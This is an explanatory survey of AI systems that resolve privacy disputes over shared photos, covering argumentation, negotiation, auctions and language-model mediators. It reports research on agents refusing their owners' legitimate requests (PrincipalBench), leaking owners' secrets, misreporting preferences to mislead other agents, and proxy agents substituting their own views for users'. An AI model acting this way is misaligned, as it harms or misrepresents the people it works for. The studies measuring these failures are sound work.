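In Mosca and Such's example, Alice's agent considers her own policy, ⟨2, 2⟩, with a total of −35. Every other audience has a higher total and fits the friends' values better. Bob and Charlie would refuse because ⟨2, 2⟩ is not the best option for the group or for either of them, so the case for it fails on all three questions. The agent tries other audiences until it reaches ⟨2, 3⟩, with a total of 31.5. No audience has a higher total, none with an equal total fits the friends' values better, and the agent expects Bob and Charlie to accept because this is the best option for the group. The case for ⟨2, 3⟩ passes all three questions, so ELVIRA recommends it.

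This debate-like procedure always selects an audience with the highest total score. The question about total scores eliminates every audience with a lower total, so the question about values can only break ties. The question about refusal changes nothing, because ELVIRA assumes that everyone accepts the audience with the highest total. Sorting the totals and breaking ties by value score would give the same recommendation. The arguments do record why each rejected audience failed, and ELVIRA can use that record in its explanations.

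ELVIRA scores leaving the photo unshared as 0, but none of the questions compares an audience with that option. So if every audience had a negative total, ELVIRA would recommend the least negative one.

#### What the proof of optimality covers

Mosca and Such prove by contradiction that ELVIRA's recommendation is always optimal and that the system finds an optimal audience whenever one exists. A better audience would need to have a higher total, have the same total with a better value score, or be accepted by the co-owners when the recommended one would be refused. In each case, one of the critical questions would already have eliminated the recommended audience.

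The proof is correct, but "optimal" means best by ELVIRA's own score among the options on its list. The proof cannot establish that the score reflects what the friends want. If multiplying utility by the value score ranks two audiences in the wrong order, the arguments will contain the same mistake. Mosca and Such also prove that swapping the people involved does not change the result, because a sum is the same in any order. The calculation is therefore role-neutral, as they require.

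ELVIRA assumes that its agents agree on the facts, so it skips every critical question about whether the description of the situation is true. This removes much of what arguments are good for. Charlie cannot object that E passes photos on, and Alice cannot answer him. The agents can differ in their preferences and value orders but not in their beliefs, even though friends who argue about a photo often disagree about what will happen to it.

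### The Jiminy advisor

Friends can usually talk before anyone posts a photo, but a smart speaker that overhears something alarming may have to act at once. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the people affected cannot send it messages in time. The Jiminy advisor therefore stores a model of each stakeholder, meaning any person or organisation with an interest in how the machine behaves. The model lists that stakeholder's norms, and the program builds arguments from them. Its designers reject both majority voting and any fixed rule that the law or the user always wins.

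*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home should call the police under the law's norms, but under the parents' norms it should tell them and not the police. The manufacturer's concern for its customers' privacy also counts against calling the police. The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose should not count as illegal, but this argument fails because the home has observed that the smoking is recreational. Two acceptable sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

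The case for calling the police involves legality and health. The case against involves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, serving customers and health. In the example's value order, legality comes first and health last. If the program compares the most important value on each side, legality wins and the home calls the police. If it compares the least important, the two sides tie, because health is on both. So a technical choice that the family would probably never hear about can determine whether the home calls the police or has no answer.

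The example also assumes that somebody has supplied a single value order for the family, the manufacturer and the state. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption because the stakeholders may not agree on one. This newer version tries several other ways of resolving a dilemma and ranks the stakeholders only as a last resort.

#### One dilemma in four steps

In their main example, a company registered in Norway has made a smart speaker that collects its users' data. The data reveal a threat that could cost many lives. Each stakeholder has two norms:

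| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Law | The device must comply with the law. A company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data-protection law. |
| Household | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that discovers a grave threat should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that discovers a threat should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. |

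Most of these norms create obligations, but the manufacturer's norm about registration only determines how to classify a fact. Liao and colleagues also allow norms that grant permissions, which serve as exceptions to obligations.

The program also needs a list of which obligations conflict. In the example, protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law and with collecting data without permission. Some conflicts work in one direction only. Protecting privacy rules out reporting the threat, but not the reverse. The table shows which obligations survive together at each step.

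| Step | What the advisor does | What can survive together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | considers each stakeholder separately | law: comply with the law; household: protect privacy; manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 2 | lets the stakeholders' arguments attack each other | either collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy |
| 3 | builds new arguments from several stakeholders' norms | either comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat, or collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
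| 4 | ranks the stakeholders for this situation | comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat |

In step 1, the household's two norms conflict, and privacy wins because the attack runs only from privacy to the other norm. The three stakeholders then make recommendations that all conflict with one another.

In step 2, complying with the law is ruled out because the argument for collecting data attacks it and it cannot attack back. The argument for protecting privacy could defend it against that attack, but privacy and compliance also conflict. Reporting the threat becomes possible again because the argument for collecting data defeats the privacy argument that had ruled it out.

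Step 3 makes the dilemma worse. Under the manufacturer's norm, the company is a legal Norwegian business, and the law's norm requires such businesses to comply with the GDPR. Together, these norms produce an argument that neither stakeholder's norms produce alone. It attacks the argument for collecting data without permission and so defends compliance with the law, which leaves three possibilities instead of two.

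Pooling norms can also spare the advisor from having to rank people. In a variation on the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for legal businesses not to protect privacy. Since permissions override obligations, the new argument defeats both the case for privacy and the case for collecting data. The only recommendation left is to comply with the law and report the threat.

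In the original example, step 4 uses special norms that determine whose norms take priority in each situation. If a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a grave threat, the law also outranks the household; otherwise the household outranks the law. Here there is a threat, so the law's arguments defeat the others. The speaker therefore complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat.

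#### How much depends on what the designers wrote

The main example remains unresolved until step 4, where ranking norms settle it. Liao and colleagues take those norms as given, so somebody has decided in advance that the law outranks the household when a threat is grave, which is the question the household and the police would argue about.

The result depends just as much on the list of conflicts. In this example, complying with the law is incompatible with protecting privacy, which is odd because the GDPR is a privacy law. If we delete that one conflict and repeat the four steps, the speaker would comply with the law and protect its users' privacy, but it would not report a danger to many lives. The law's arguments would still defeat the manufacturer's, but nothing would defeat the case for privacy, which rules out reporting the threat.

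Liao and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The advisor can handle only situations that its stakeholders foresaw, although they can amend their norms later, as legislators do. It may also end with several equally justified recommendations. Each further step can increase the number of possible sets of arguments exponentially, so a self-driving car might have to use the best answer available when time runs out. For sensitive decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping at the first step that resolves the dilemma, partly because stakeholders may not want their rivals to combine other people's norms with their own. The article supports the design with proofs and worked examples, so it remains unclear how real stakeholders would react to the advisor's recommendations.

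Much of this would also apply to photographs. Suppose Bob regards his birthday party as a private occasion, and Charlie holds that pictures of private occasions should stay among close friends. Neither norm alone restricts a photo of the party, but together they do. Alice could reasonably object that she accepts Bob's description of the party but not what Charlie infers from it. If the friends needed a ranking, they could agree that whoever looks worst in a photo takes priority. That norm would be role-neutral, unlike one that favoured the uploader, because it applies the same way no matter who uploaded the picture.

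### Arguments compared with scores

Arguments handle exceptions better than scores do. If Alice promised not to photograph that evening, an agent that uses only scores has to express the promise as a very large loss, which a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh. An argument based on the promise can defeat every proposal to share the photo, unless Bob and Charlie release her from it. Arguments are also easier to correct, because someone who spots a mistake can attack the claim that contains it. To correct a total of 31.5, Charlie would first have to find which of the many numbers behind it is wrong.

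Scores are better than arguments for comparing amounts. They can show that Charlie's job matters more than E's slight disappointment, and that several small gains may outweigh one loss. The argument systems described here don't consider how large a concern is or how many people share it. In the smart-home example, two of the three stakeholders oppose calling the police, but being in the majority does not strengthen their case. This protects a minority with a good argument, but it can also let one person's minor concern override everyone else's.

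The greatest practical difficulty is that somebody has to write down the necessary knowledge. *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest* (Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney) describes a program that builds the case for an action and generates the critical questions itself, but it needs a description of the situation in a suitable form. The Jiminy example has only six norms and five possible obligations, but somebody still has to check ten pairs of obligations for conflicts. With 50 obligations, there would be 1,225 pairs. A score also depends on its designers' choices, but once they have made them, the same formula applies to any photo.

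A system could use arguments to settle disputed facts and eliminate options that break a promise or another firm norm, then rank the remaining options by score. ELVIRA instead calculates the scores first and uses arguments to justify the winning option, so arguments can never be used to eliminate an option that scores well.

Language models could make the knowledge much easier to collect. If Bob could type that his birthday was private and a model turned his message into a norm, nobody would have to write his norms in logical notation. Research on Jiminy may be moving towards conversation, since a University of Luxembourg project page lists a successor called Dialogue Jiminy. An agent that handles photographs also has less need to collect norms in advance, because it can hold a picture back while it asks everyone for their reasons.

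However, a single mistaken argument can reverse a verdict. Alice's answer about resharing changed the result under Charlie's value order, and it would have done the same if a model had misread her message or made the answer up. In a safer design, the model would draft the arguments, each friend would confirm their own, and a conventional program would calculate which ones survive. The same arguments would then always produce the same result. The friends would also need to check the list of conflicts, because a model could easily add a plausible but wrong one, such as the conflict between obeying the law and protecting privacy.

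## Personal agents that bargain for their owners

Alice, Bob and Charlie could each have an agent that tries to get the best deal for its owner, instead of relying on one mediator. ELVIRA also gives each friend an agent, but those agents share information and look for the highest total score. Bargaining agents have conflicting goals, so an agent may get its owner a better deal by misleading the others. An agent may also be wrong about what its owner wants.

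### One proposal from each side

Such and Rovatsos (2014), in *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, designed a procedure for two agents whose owners appear in the same photo. Each owner has a closeness to every possible viewer, from 0 to 10, and sets a threshold that a viewer must reach to see the photo. Owners can also list exceptions. A deal is a complete list of who sees the photo. Its utility for an owner falls as the threshold needed to produce it moves away from the one they wanted, and it falls with each exception, because people find policies with many exceptions hard to follow:

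utility = (1 − exceptions/viewers) × (10 − distance between thresholds).

In this "one-step protocol", each agent proposes one deal, and both must accept the proposal with the higher product of the two agents' utilities. A coin toss settles ties.

Suppose another photo shows only Alice and Bob, and four people might see it. Alice's closeness to them is 10, 6, 4 and 1, and her threshold is 5, so she would admit the first two. Bob's closeness is 8, 6, 7 and 4, and his threshold is 4, so he would admit all four. The last two columns show what happens if Bob's agent falsely reports a threshold of 0.

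| Who sees the photo | Alice | Bob | Product | Bob, misreported | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 6.75 | 67.5 | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 | **81** | 5 | 45 |
| all four | 6 | 10 | 60 | 10 | **60** |

With honest reports, the first three viewers get access. Such and Rovatsos give lower utilities for Bob in the first and third rows (5 and 7.5), apparently because they count exceptions that a threshold of 5 would make unnecessary. The same deal still wins under their figures, with a product of 67.5.

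Each agent does best by proposing the deal with the highest product, choosing its owner's favourite if several deals tie. This strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent can gain by changing its proposal while the other keeps to the strategy.

Finding that deal takes a lot of computing, because each additional viewer in dispute doubles the number of possible deals. With more than 40 possible viewers, an exact search had not finished after seven days. Such and Rovatsos therefore tried shortcuts. One settles one viewer at a time, always choosing the option that loses the least utility, and takes 30 milliseconds for 200 viewers. They estimate that it loses about 10 per cent of the utility. Another also reconsiders choices that the first one discarded. Stopping it after half a second loses less than 3 per cent of the utility it reaches after 100 seconds. Nobody knows how far either result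 is from the best deal for 200 viewers, since no exact search could finish. In the smaller cases that an exact search could solve, the less favoured owner always got at least 7.5 out of 10, though the preferences and friendships were random.

### Why misreporting can pay

The equilibrium concerns only what the agents propose. The agents calculate the products from their owners' reported thresholds, and a false report can change which deal wins. If Bob's agent claims that he would share the photo with complete strangers, leaving out the fourth viewer seems to lower his utility by a lot. All four people then see the photo. Bob's true utility rises from 9 to 10, while Alice's falls from 9 to 6.

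Replacing the product with another rule would not solve the problem in general, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one option from people's reported rankings, where people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. If nobody can ever get an option they truly prefer by reporting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same person's favourite among the options that can win always wins.

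The theorem guarantees only that, under every other rule of this kind, somebody could gain from a false report in at least one situation. It does not imply that lying always helps, or that people can work out when it does. Majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. Adding chance to a rule does not help much. Gibbard showed in 1978 that an honest rule with a random element must be a lottery between rules that allow only two outcomes and rules in which one person's report decides everything. For example, the friends could draw lots for who sets the audience. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but Alice's policy might be adopted in full when a compromise would have suited all three better.

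### Misleading an agent that learns from behaviour

An agent that learns from people's actions instead of asking them can also be misled. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person, called the principal, whose wishes it does not know at first and learns from the person's actions. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several principals, with a machine that watches each of them act and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each principal now wants the machine to favour them, whereas a single principal wants it to learn their true wishes. Gibbard's theorems about voting apply in much the same way to the actions the machine learns from.

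Suppose an agent sets the audience size for joint photos to the average of the audience sizes Alice and Bob choose for their own photos. Alice shares hers with 20 people, and Bob wants joint photos to reach 50. If he shares his own with 50, the average is 35, but if he shares them with 80, the average is 50. With N people, the most effective audience size to demonstrate is N times the one you want, minus the sum of everyone else's.

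In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a widely used family of learning methods can be misled in this way because it matches the average of the demonstrations. A program can quickly calculate the most misleading demonstration, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent this. In the first paper's experiment, two simulated people each showed a machine a route through a grid of 30 squares. The second person did best with an honest route when the two wanted partly the same things, but a misleading route worked better when they wanted entirely different things.

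However, misleading demonstrations can reduce a person's own reward. To pull the average up to 50, Bob has to show his own photos to 30 more people than he would like. Fickinger and colleagues weight a person's reward from the demonstration by β and their reward from what the machine does later by 1. If rewards are whole numbers, a misleading demonstration loses the person at least β and gains them at most the largest reward the machine could bring, so honesty is best once β is larger than that reward. Smaller weights also help. In a vote by three people on three options, somebody could gain by misreporting in a third of the possible cases when votes had no other consequences, but in only a ninth when the vote itself mattered to the voter as much as the result.

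This favours learning from how people share their own photos rather than from a questionnaire, where they lose nothing by answering falsely. But if an agent observes a few choices and then makes hundreds of decisions, a person can mislead it for a while with little loss.

### Paying to change the outcome

Payments offer another way around the theorem. Under the Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, people bid for the outcome they want, and the outcome with the highest total wins. Anyone whose bid changes the result pays an amount equal to the net loss this causes the others. Suppose the friends are deciding whether to share a photo at all. Alice bids 6 and Bob bids 3 for sharing it, while Charlie bids 7 against.

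| | Bid | Result without this person | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 for | 3 for, 7 against: not shared | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| Bob | 3 for | 6 for, 7 against: not shared | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Charlie | 7 against | 9 for, 0 against: shared | 0 |

Sharing wins by 9 to 7. If the bids are honest, Alice gets something worth 6 to her for a tax of 4. Bidding 5 would not have lowered her tax, which depends only on the other two bids. If she had bid 3, the photo would have stayed private and she would have lost her net gain of 2. Charlie could have blocked the photo by bidding 10, but his tax would have been 9 for a result worth 7 to him. An honest bid is never worse than any other, because a person's bid can change the outcome but not the tax they owe for a given outcome.

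This does not contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because their theorem allows people to have any preferences. The Clarke tax assumes that everyone would rather pay less and can express what an outcome is worth to them as an amount.

The tax has two drawbacks. First, the five points that Alice and Bob pay have to leave the group. If Charlie received them as compensation, he could profit by raising his bid, since a bid of 8 would increase both of their taxes. Second, friends can collude to avoid the tax. If Alice and Bob each bid 10, sharing would win even without one of their bids, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything.

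Ulusoy and Yolum (2020), in *Agents for Preserving Privacy*, adapt the tax to shared photos in a system called PANO. Agents bid points for one of three actions: not sharing, sharing with a limited audience, or sharing publicly. Points earned with one group of co-owners are valid only within that group. Otherwise two people could save up points on trivial photos and use them to overrule a third person on a sensitive one. PANO also sets a minimum and a maximum bid, so that an agent with many points cannot dominate and everyone knows the most others can bid. After each auction, every participant receives half the maximum bid, so an agent cannot bid the maximum every time and has to save for the photos that matter most to its owner.

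These rules weaken the case for honest bidding. Points are useful only for later photos, so Charlie's best bid now depends on what he expects his friends to post next month. His agent also cannot show that a photo matters more to him than the maximum bid allows. Ulusoy and Yolum also refer to agents spending points on their bids as well as on any tax. If a bid uses up points even when it does not change the result, the argument for honesty no longer holds.

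They also built an agent, PANOLA, that learns how to bid. It starts close to its owner's stated valuation and rates each range of possible bids by past results. Winning raises a range's rating, while high bids and taxes lower it. In simulated auctions over 100 items, PANOLA faced an opponent that always backed a different action and bid the same amount. PANOLA won every auction after the first few when it had unlimited points, and about 60 per cent of auctions under PANO's budgets.

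Ulusoy and Yolum conclude that learning protects privacy better, but they measure only how often an agent wins. An agent can win more often by overbidding and still leave its owner worse off after tax. Its wins also mean that people with less skilful agents lose more decisions about their own pictures. Such and Rovatsos mention two further objections to this kind of tax. Users may not understand the auction well enough to bid sensibly, and the winning bid alone determines the audience, even when a compromise might have been possible.

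### Arguing without revealing everything

Agents can persuade each other by giving reasons, but the reasons may be private too. Charlie might object to E seeing a photo because E passes pictures on. He might also have told his employer, who knows E, that he was ill the day it was taken. The second reason is stronger, but he may not want Alice's agent to know it.

Di Scala and Yolum (2023), in *PACCART*, describe an agent that limits what it reveals in a dispute. Two agents take turns adding arguments from what they know about their owners, either to attack the other side's case or to defend their own. An agent that cannot or will not continue gives up. Three settings control how much comes out:

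- Scope is how many useful arguments the agent adds at once. It can use all of them or only the shortest.
- Division sorts the owner's information into levels, from what they mind revealing least to what they mind most.
- Dedication is the chance that the agent moves on to the next level when it runs out of arguments, instead of giving up.

With four levels and a dedication of 75 per cent, an agent has to move on three times to reach the most private level, so the chance that it is willing to do so is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. With ten levels, the chance is 0.75⁹, or 7.5 per cent.

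Di Scala and Yolum set 80 combinations of these settings against one another in 200 artificial disputes, for a total of 1,280,000 runs. Adding only the shortest argument at each turn helped agents win and keep information private. Finer division and lower dedication protected more information but lost more disputes. Agents that never moved beyond the first level won far less often than those with a dedication of 25 per cent, and concealed little more information.

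In a second experiment, Di Scala and Yolum matched the settings to five types of user, based on how much people know about privacy and how hard they try to protect it. An agent without these settings won 18.5 per cent of its disputes and kept 66 per cent of its information private. The personalised agents did better on both measures, and the average of the two was between 0.6 and 0.7 for every type. Di Scala and Yolum take this as evidence that the agent treats different users fairly.

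However, the average does not show that the agent for "fundamentalists", who know and care most about privacy, concealed the most and won the least. It gives up early to keep its owner's reasons private, but losing may mean that the photo goes to people its owner wanted to exclude. For Charlie, that could be much worse than admitting that he does not trust E. An agent should ask its owner whether they would rather expose the photo or their reasons, because the answer probably differs from photo to photo.

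The user study collected 105 valid responses to a survey about trust, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants gave a basic arguing agent 2.86 and the full version 3.47. When they rated the basic agent again at the end, they gave it 2.36. The eight people who classed themselves as fundamentalists also trusted the full version more than the basic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the participants rated descriptions of an agent they had never used. Reading about four improvements in a row may also have led them to rate the improved agent higher, and the lower second rating for the unchanged basic agent is consistent with this.

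### Advice or delegation

Language models can bargain in ordinary language, but how much of the bargaining should people hand over to them? *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three arrangements with 243 people in 81 groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently, and nobody knew the others' values. In each of nine turns, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. Players received a bonus based on their gains.

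Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had planned. A Delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players decided at every turn whether to use the help.

| | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gain | p-value before correction |
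|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.006 | 0.89 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.51 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.03 |

The remaining 21 per cent wanted no help. The changes are measured as shares of the greatest gain possible in a game, and groups without AI had achieved a share of 0.537. The Delegate's result is only suggestive, because its p-value rises to 0.10 after correcting for the three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without it.

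Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", in which people changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious, even-looking trades. The results only partly support this. Accepted offers made with the Advisor's help created almost as much value per trade as those made by the Delegate (3.20 and 3.29), and there were about as many of them. The larger difference was in the offers people made without help, which created 2.68 per trade in Advisor games and 3.11 in Delegate games. People may have followed the Delegate's example, or its trades may have left better ones available. Time may also have mattered, since the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn. That left people less time to consider the Advisor's suggestions, while the Delegate's users had none to consider.

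The experiment also gave the model the exact value of every outcome to its owner, information that a real personal agent lacks. Players who overrode good advice were usually wrong, but when Alice overrides her agent's proposal for a photo, she may be correcting its mistake about what she wants. The people who preferred the Advisor often mentioned control, and their preference seems sensible for decisions like Alice's. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts unless its owner objects within a short time.

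### Staying loyal under pressure

Language models usually learn to help whoever is talking to them, which becomes a fault when that person is bargaining against the agent's owner. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent asking 15,000 dollars for a used car. The owner would accept 12,000 but wants to keep that secret. A buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and a careless agent tells him. The agent could also give in to an ultimatum or hint that the owner is in a hurry.

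The PrincipalBench test contains 75 conversations of this kind. Some check for the opposite fault, where an agent refuses a reasonable request from its owner, such as summarising the owner's notes. Other language models play the people who put pressure on the agent, and a model judges whether the agent harmed its owner by leaking information, giving in or refusing.

Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the conversations. Nine harmed their owners in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, one in 46 per cent, and three in 54 to 75 per cent. The worst three failed mainly by refusing their owners' legitimate requests, which they did in 67 per cent of cases, while they leaked information in only 3 per cent. The better nine made both mistakes at similar rates, 14 and 12 per cent. On new conversations, their leak rate rose to 18 per cent.

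Giving agents written rules, such as to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims they cannot verify, helped some of the better models but made the worst three refuse even more. Some agents then mistook their own owners for the stranger. This happened nine times in a separate test of 12 conversations. Labelling each message with its reader reduced that to three.

From these results and from attempts to train smaller models, Li and Shi argue that a structural limit makes reducing leaks increase refusals, and vice versa. Their evidence shows that several methods failed to reduce both, but it doesn't show that every method would fail. In one run with the rules and the labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite harmed its owner in none of the 36 conversations. Human opponents may find weaknesses that scripted models miss. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputes over the phone.

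The rules would also need to change for friends. Bob's agent should not treat Alice as a hostile stranger, and a compromise about a photo often depends on some honesty about what each person minds. The agent needs Bob to specify clearly what it may tell Alice and what it may use only to judge her proposals.

### How well a stand-in represents its person

Even a loyal agent can misrepresent its owner. Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. This test is useful but incomplete, because it checks only the outcome. If the friends would also have chosen ⟨2, 3⟩ with Charlie present, his agent passes even if it gives reasons he would find embarrassing.

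*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where language-model agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns as text. It then periodically joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. A voting rule that compares statements in pairs picks the winner. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

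To test whether the agents expressed individual views, the study measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means that their meanings point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From stored memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

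In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions written from longer memories were slightly more similar to one another. The model seems to have filled gaps in its knowledge of the user with its own usual answer. The evidence is indirect, because people who agree also write similar opinions, and people who completed an interview may already have had more unusual views. A direct test would be to show users the opinions and ask whether they agree with them.

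The site's tests of the winning statements have the same weakness. Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others in ten discussions, and had two language models, rather than the users themselves, judge which statements matched the users' profiles. The researchers conclude that specific proposals represent people less well than general ones. But the judges disagreed about the most specific method, which beat a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons according to one judge and 87 per cent according to the other.

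Users could correct their agents, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's stored memory affects only its future opinions, so the more discussions an agent has joined, the more old mistakes its user has to find and fix one by one.

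For photographs, correcting a decision afterwards helps even less, because E may have seen the picture by the time Charlie reads the email. Charlie's agent could settle routine photos by itself, but it should ask him a short question first when the picture or the audience is unlike anything he has decided on before. The topic interviews on Habermolt suggest that such a question brings out views that a general profile misses.

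## Language models that draft proposals and guide discussion

The agents on Habermolt stand in for absent people. A language model can also work for a whole group, either by writing a proposal that everyone might accept or by facilitating a discussion, which means guiding it without deciding for the group. The best-known program that writes proposals is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who regards communication as the route to mutual understanding. The Habermas Machine writes a text about what the members of a group have in common, whereas ELVIRA picks from a list of options.

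### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate group statements from these opinions, for example 32 of them.
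3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate. The program turns the predictions into one ranking per person.
4. A combination rule called the Schulze method merges the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, which determines the group's first statement.
6. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The program uses the opinions, the statement and the critiques to produce revised candidates, and the members rank those too.
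7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs. Suppose three people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle. The method resolves the cycle by also counting chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest win. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 5 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of 4. A therefore wins. The method avoids the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem only by letting a third statement affect how two others rank. If there are only three people and their rankings form a cycle, every majority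 is 2 to 1 and all the statements tie.

An earlier version of the program, from 2022, combined predictions of how strongly each person would agree, instead of rankings. Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because they don't require comparing how strongly different people feel, and because people gain less by exaggerating. But a ranking doesn't distinguish Charlie's fear for his job from a mild dislike. People can still misstate their opinions, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that regular users might learn how to manipulate the result.

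When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the predicted election contributed most to people's approval of the statements, more than the writing did. The election's reward model, which DeepMind had trained on participants' own rankings, also predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training. Simply asking a chatbot to write a compromise would therefore leave out the most useful component, at least with the models of that time.

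For a photograph, the main difficulty is turning a text into a decision about who may see it. The program might write that good friends may see the picture as long as nobody passes it on, and Alice, Bob and Charlie might all rank that statement first. But Alice may think "good friends" includes E, while Charlie thinks it excludes D. The round of critiques could expose the misunderstanding, but only if one of them asks who counts as a good friend. An agent for photographs should attach a list of viewers to every candidate statement, so that the friends rank the audience together with the wording.

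### What the experiments found

According to Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of up to five. Participants compared the program's statements with others written by people playing the role of mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts the preference for the AI statements at just over 56 per cent. That is modestly above the 50 per cent expected if people had no preference, but the program took seconds while the human mediators took minutes.

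People approved of the statements revised after the critiques more than the first ones, and Tessler and colleagues report that this held even after allowing for the extra time people had invested. Groups were also less divided on the issues afterwards, and a sample chosen to represent the UK population produced similar results. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional weight, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise.

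These results come from a system built on Chinchilla, a language model that Tessler and colleagues call relatively small and dated, so newer models may well write better statements. The comparison also doesn't show that the system outperforms professional mediators, who do much more than write summaries.

People's approval of the system may partly reflect what they believe about it. According to the summary in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. People might trust it less if they knew that a different combination rule would have produced a different winning statement.

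Tessler and colleagues divide fairness into three conditions: the rule for combining rankings should weigh people properly, the predicted rankings should be equally accurate for everyone, and the candidate statements should cover the range of views. The second could easily fail for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their opinions. The experiments did little to ensure the third, since the program only avoided presenting identical statements. People ranked the finalists themselves, so a wrong prediction could not force a statement on anyone, but it could eliminate one they would have preferred. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which would help. With three friends and a handful of statements, an agent could ask for their rankings instead of predicting them.

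Predictions become necessary in large groups. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 tables of ten people, each producing a statement. The program would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten resulting statements. This makes each step easier to check, but it can distort the outcome. If each statement counts as one voice at the next stage and the majority's favourite wins at each stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters can determine the result, a total of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, or under 22 per cent of the residents.

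### Whether a mediator should aim for agreement

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces, whose moral views it includes and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani takes Volpe to mean that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together. On this reading, nobody should steer a deliberation towards consensus, even if the participants like the result.

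Palomo Hernández argues that the program's design reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Its developers judge it by efficiency, fairness and the number of people it can handle. Participants write twice and rank twice, always in private, so they never have to defend an opinion to somebody who disagrees. The procedure also has to end with a statement, so it cannot conclude that people's positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández considers this a misreading of Habermas, who held that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and who in 2022 called consensus "unattainable".

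Some of this criticism applies better to the earlier version. Palomo Hernández calls the program's approach to fairness utilitarian because it adds up predicted agreement, but the 2024 system combines rankings. He also objects that it treats preferences as fixed before the discussion starts, although groups were less divided afterwards. His deeper objection still holds despite that finding, because people who change their minds after reading a summary have not exchanged reasons with each other.

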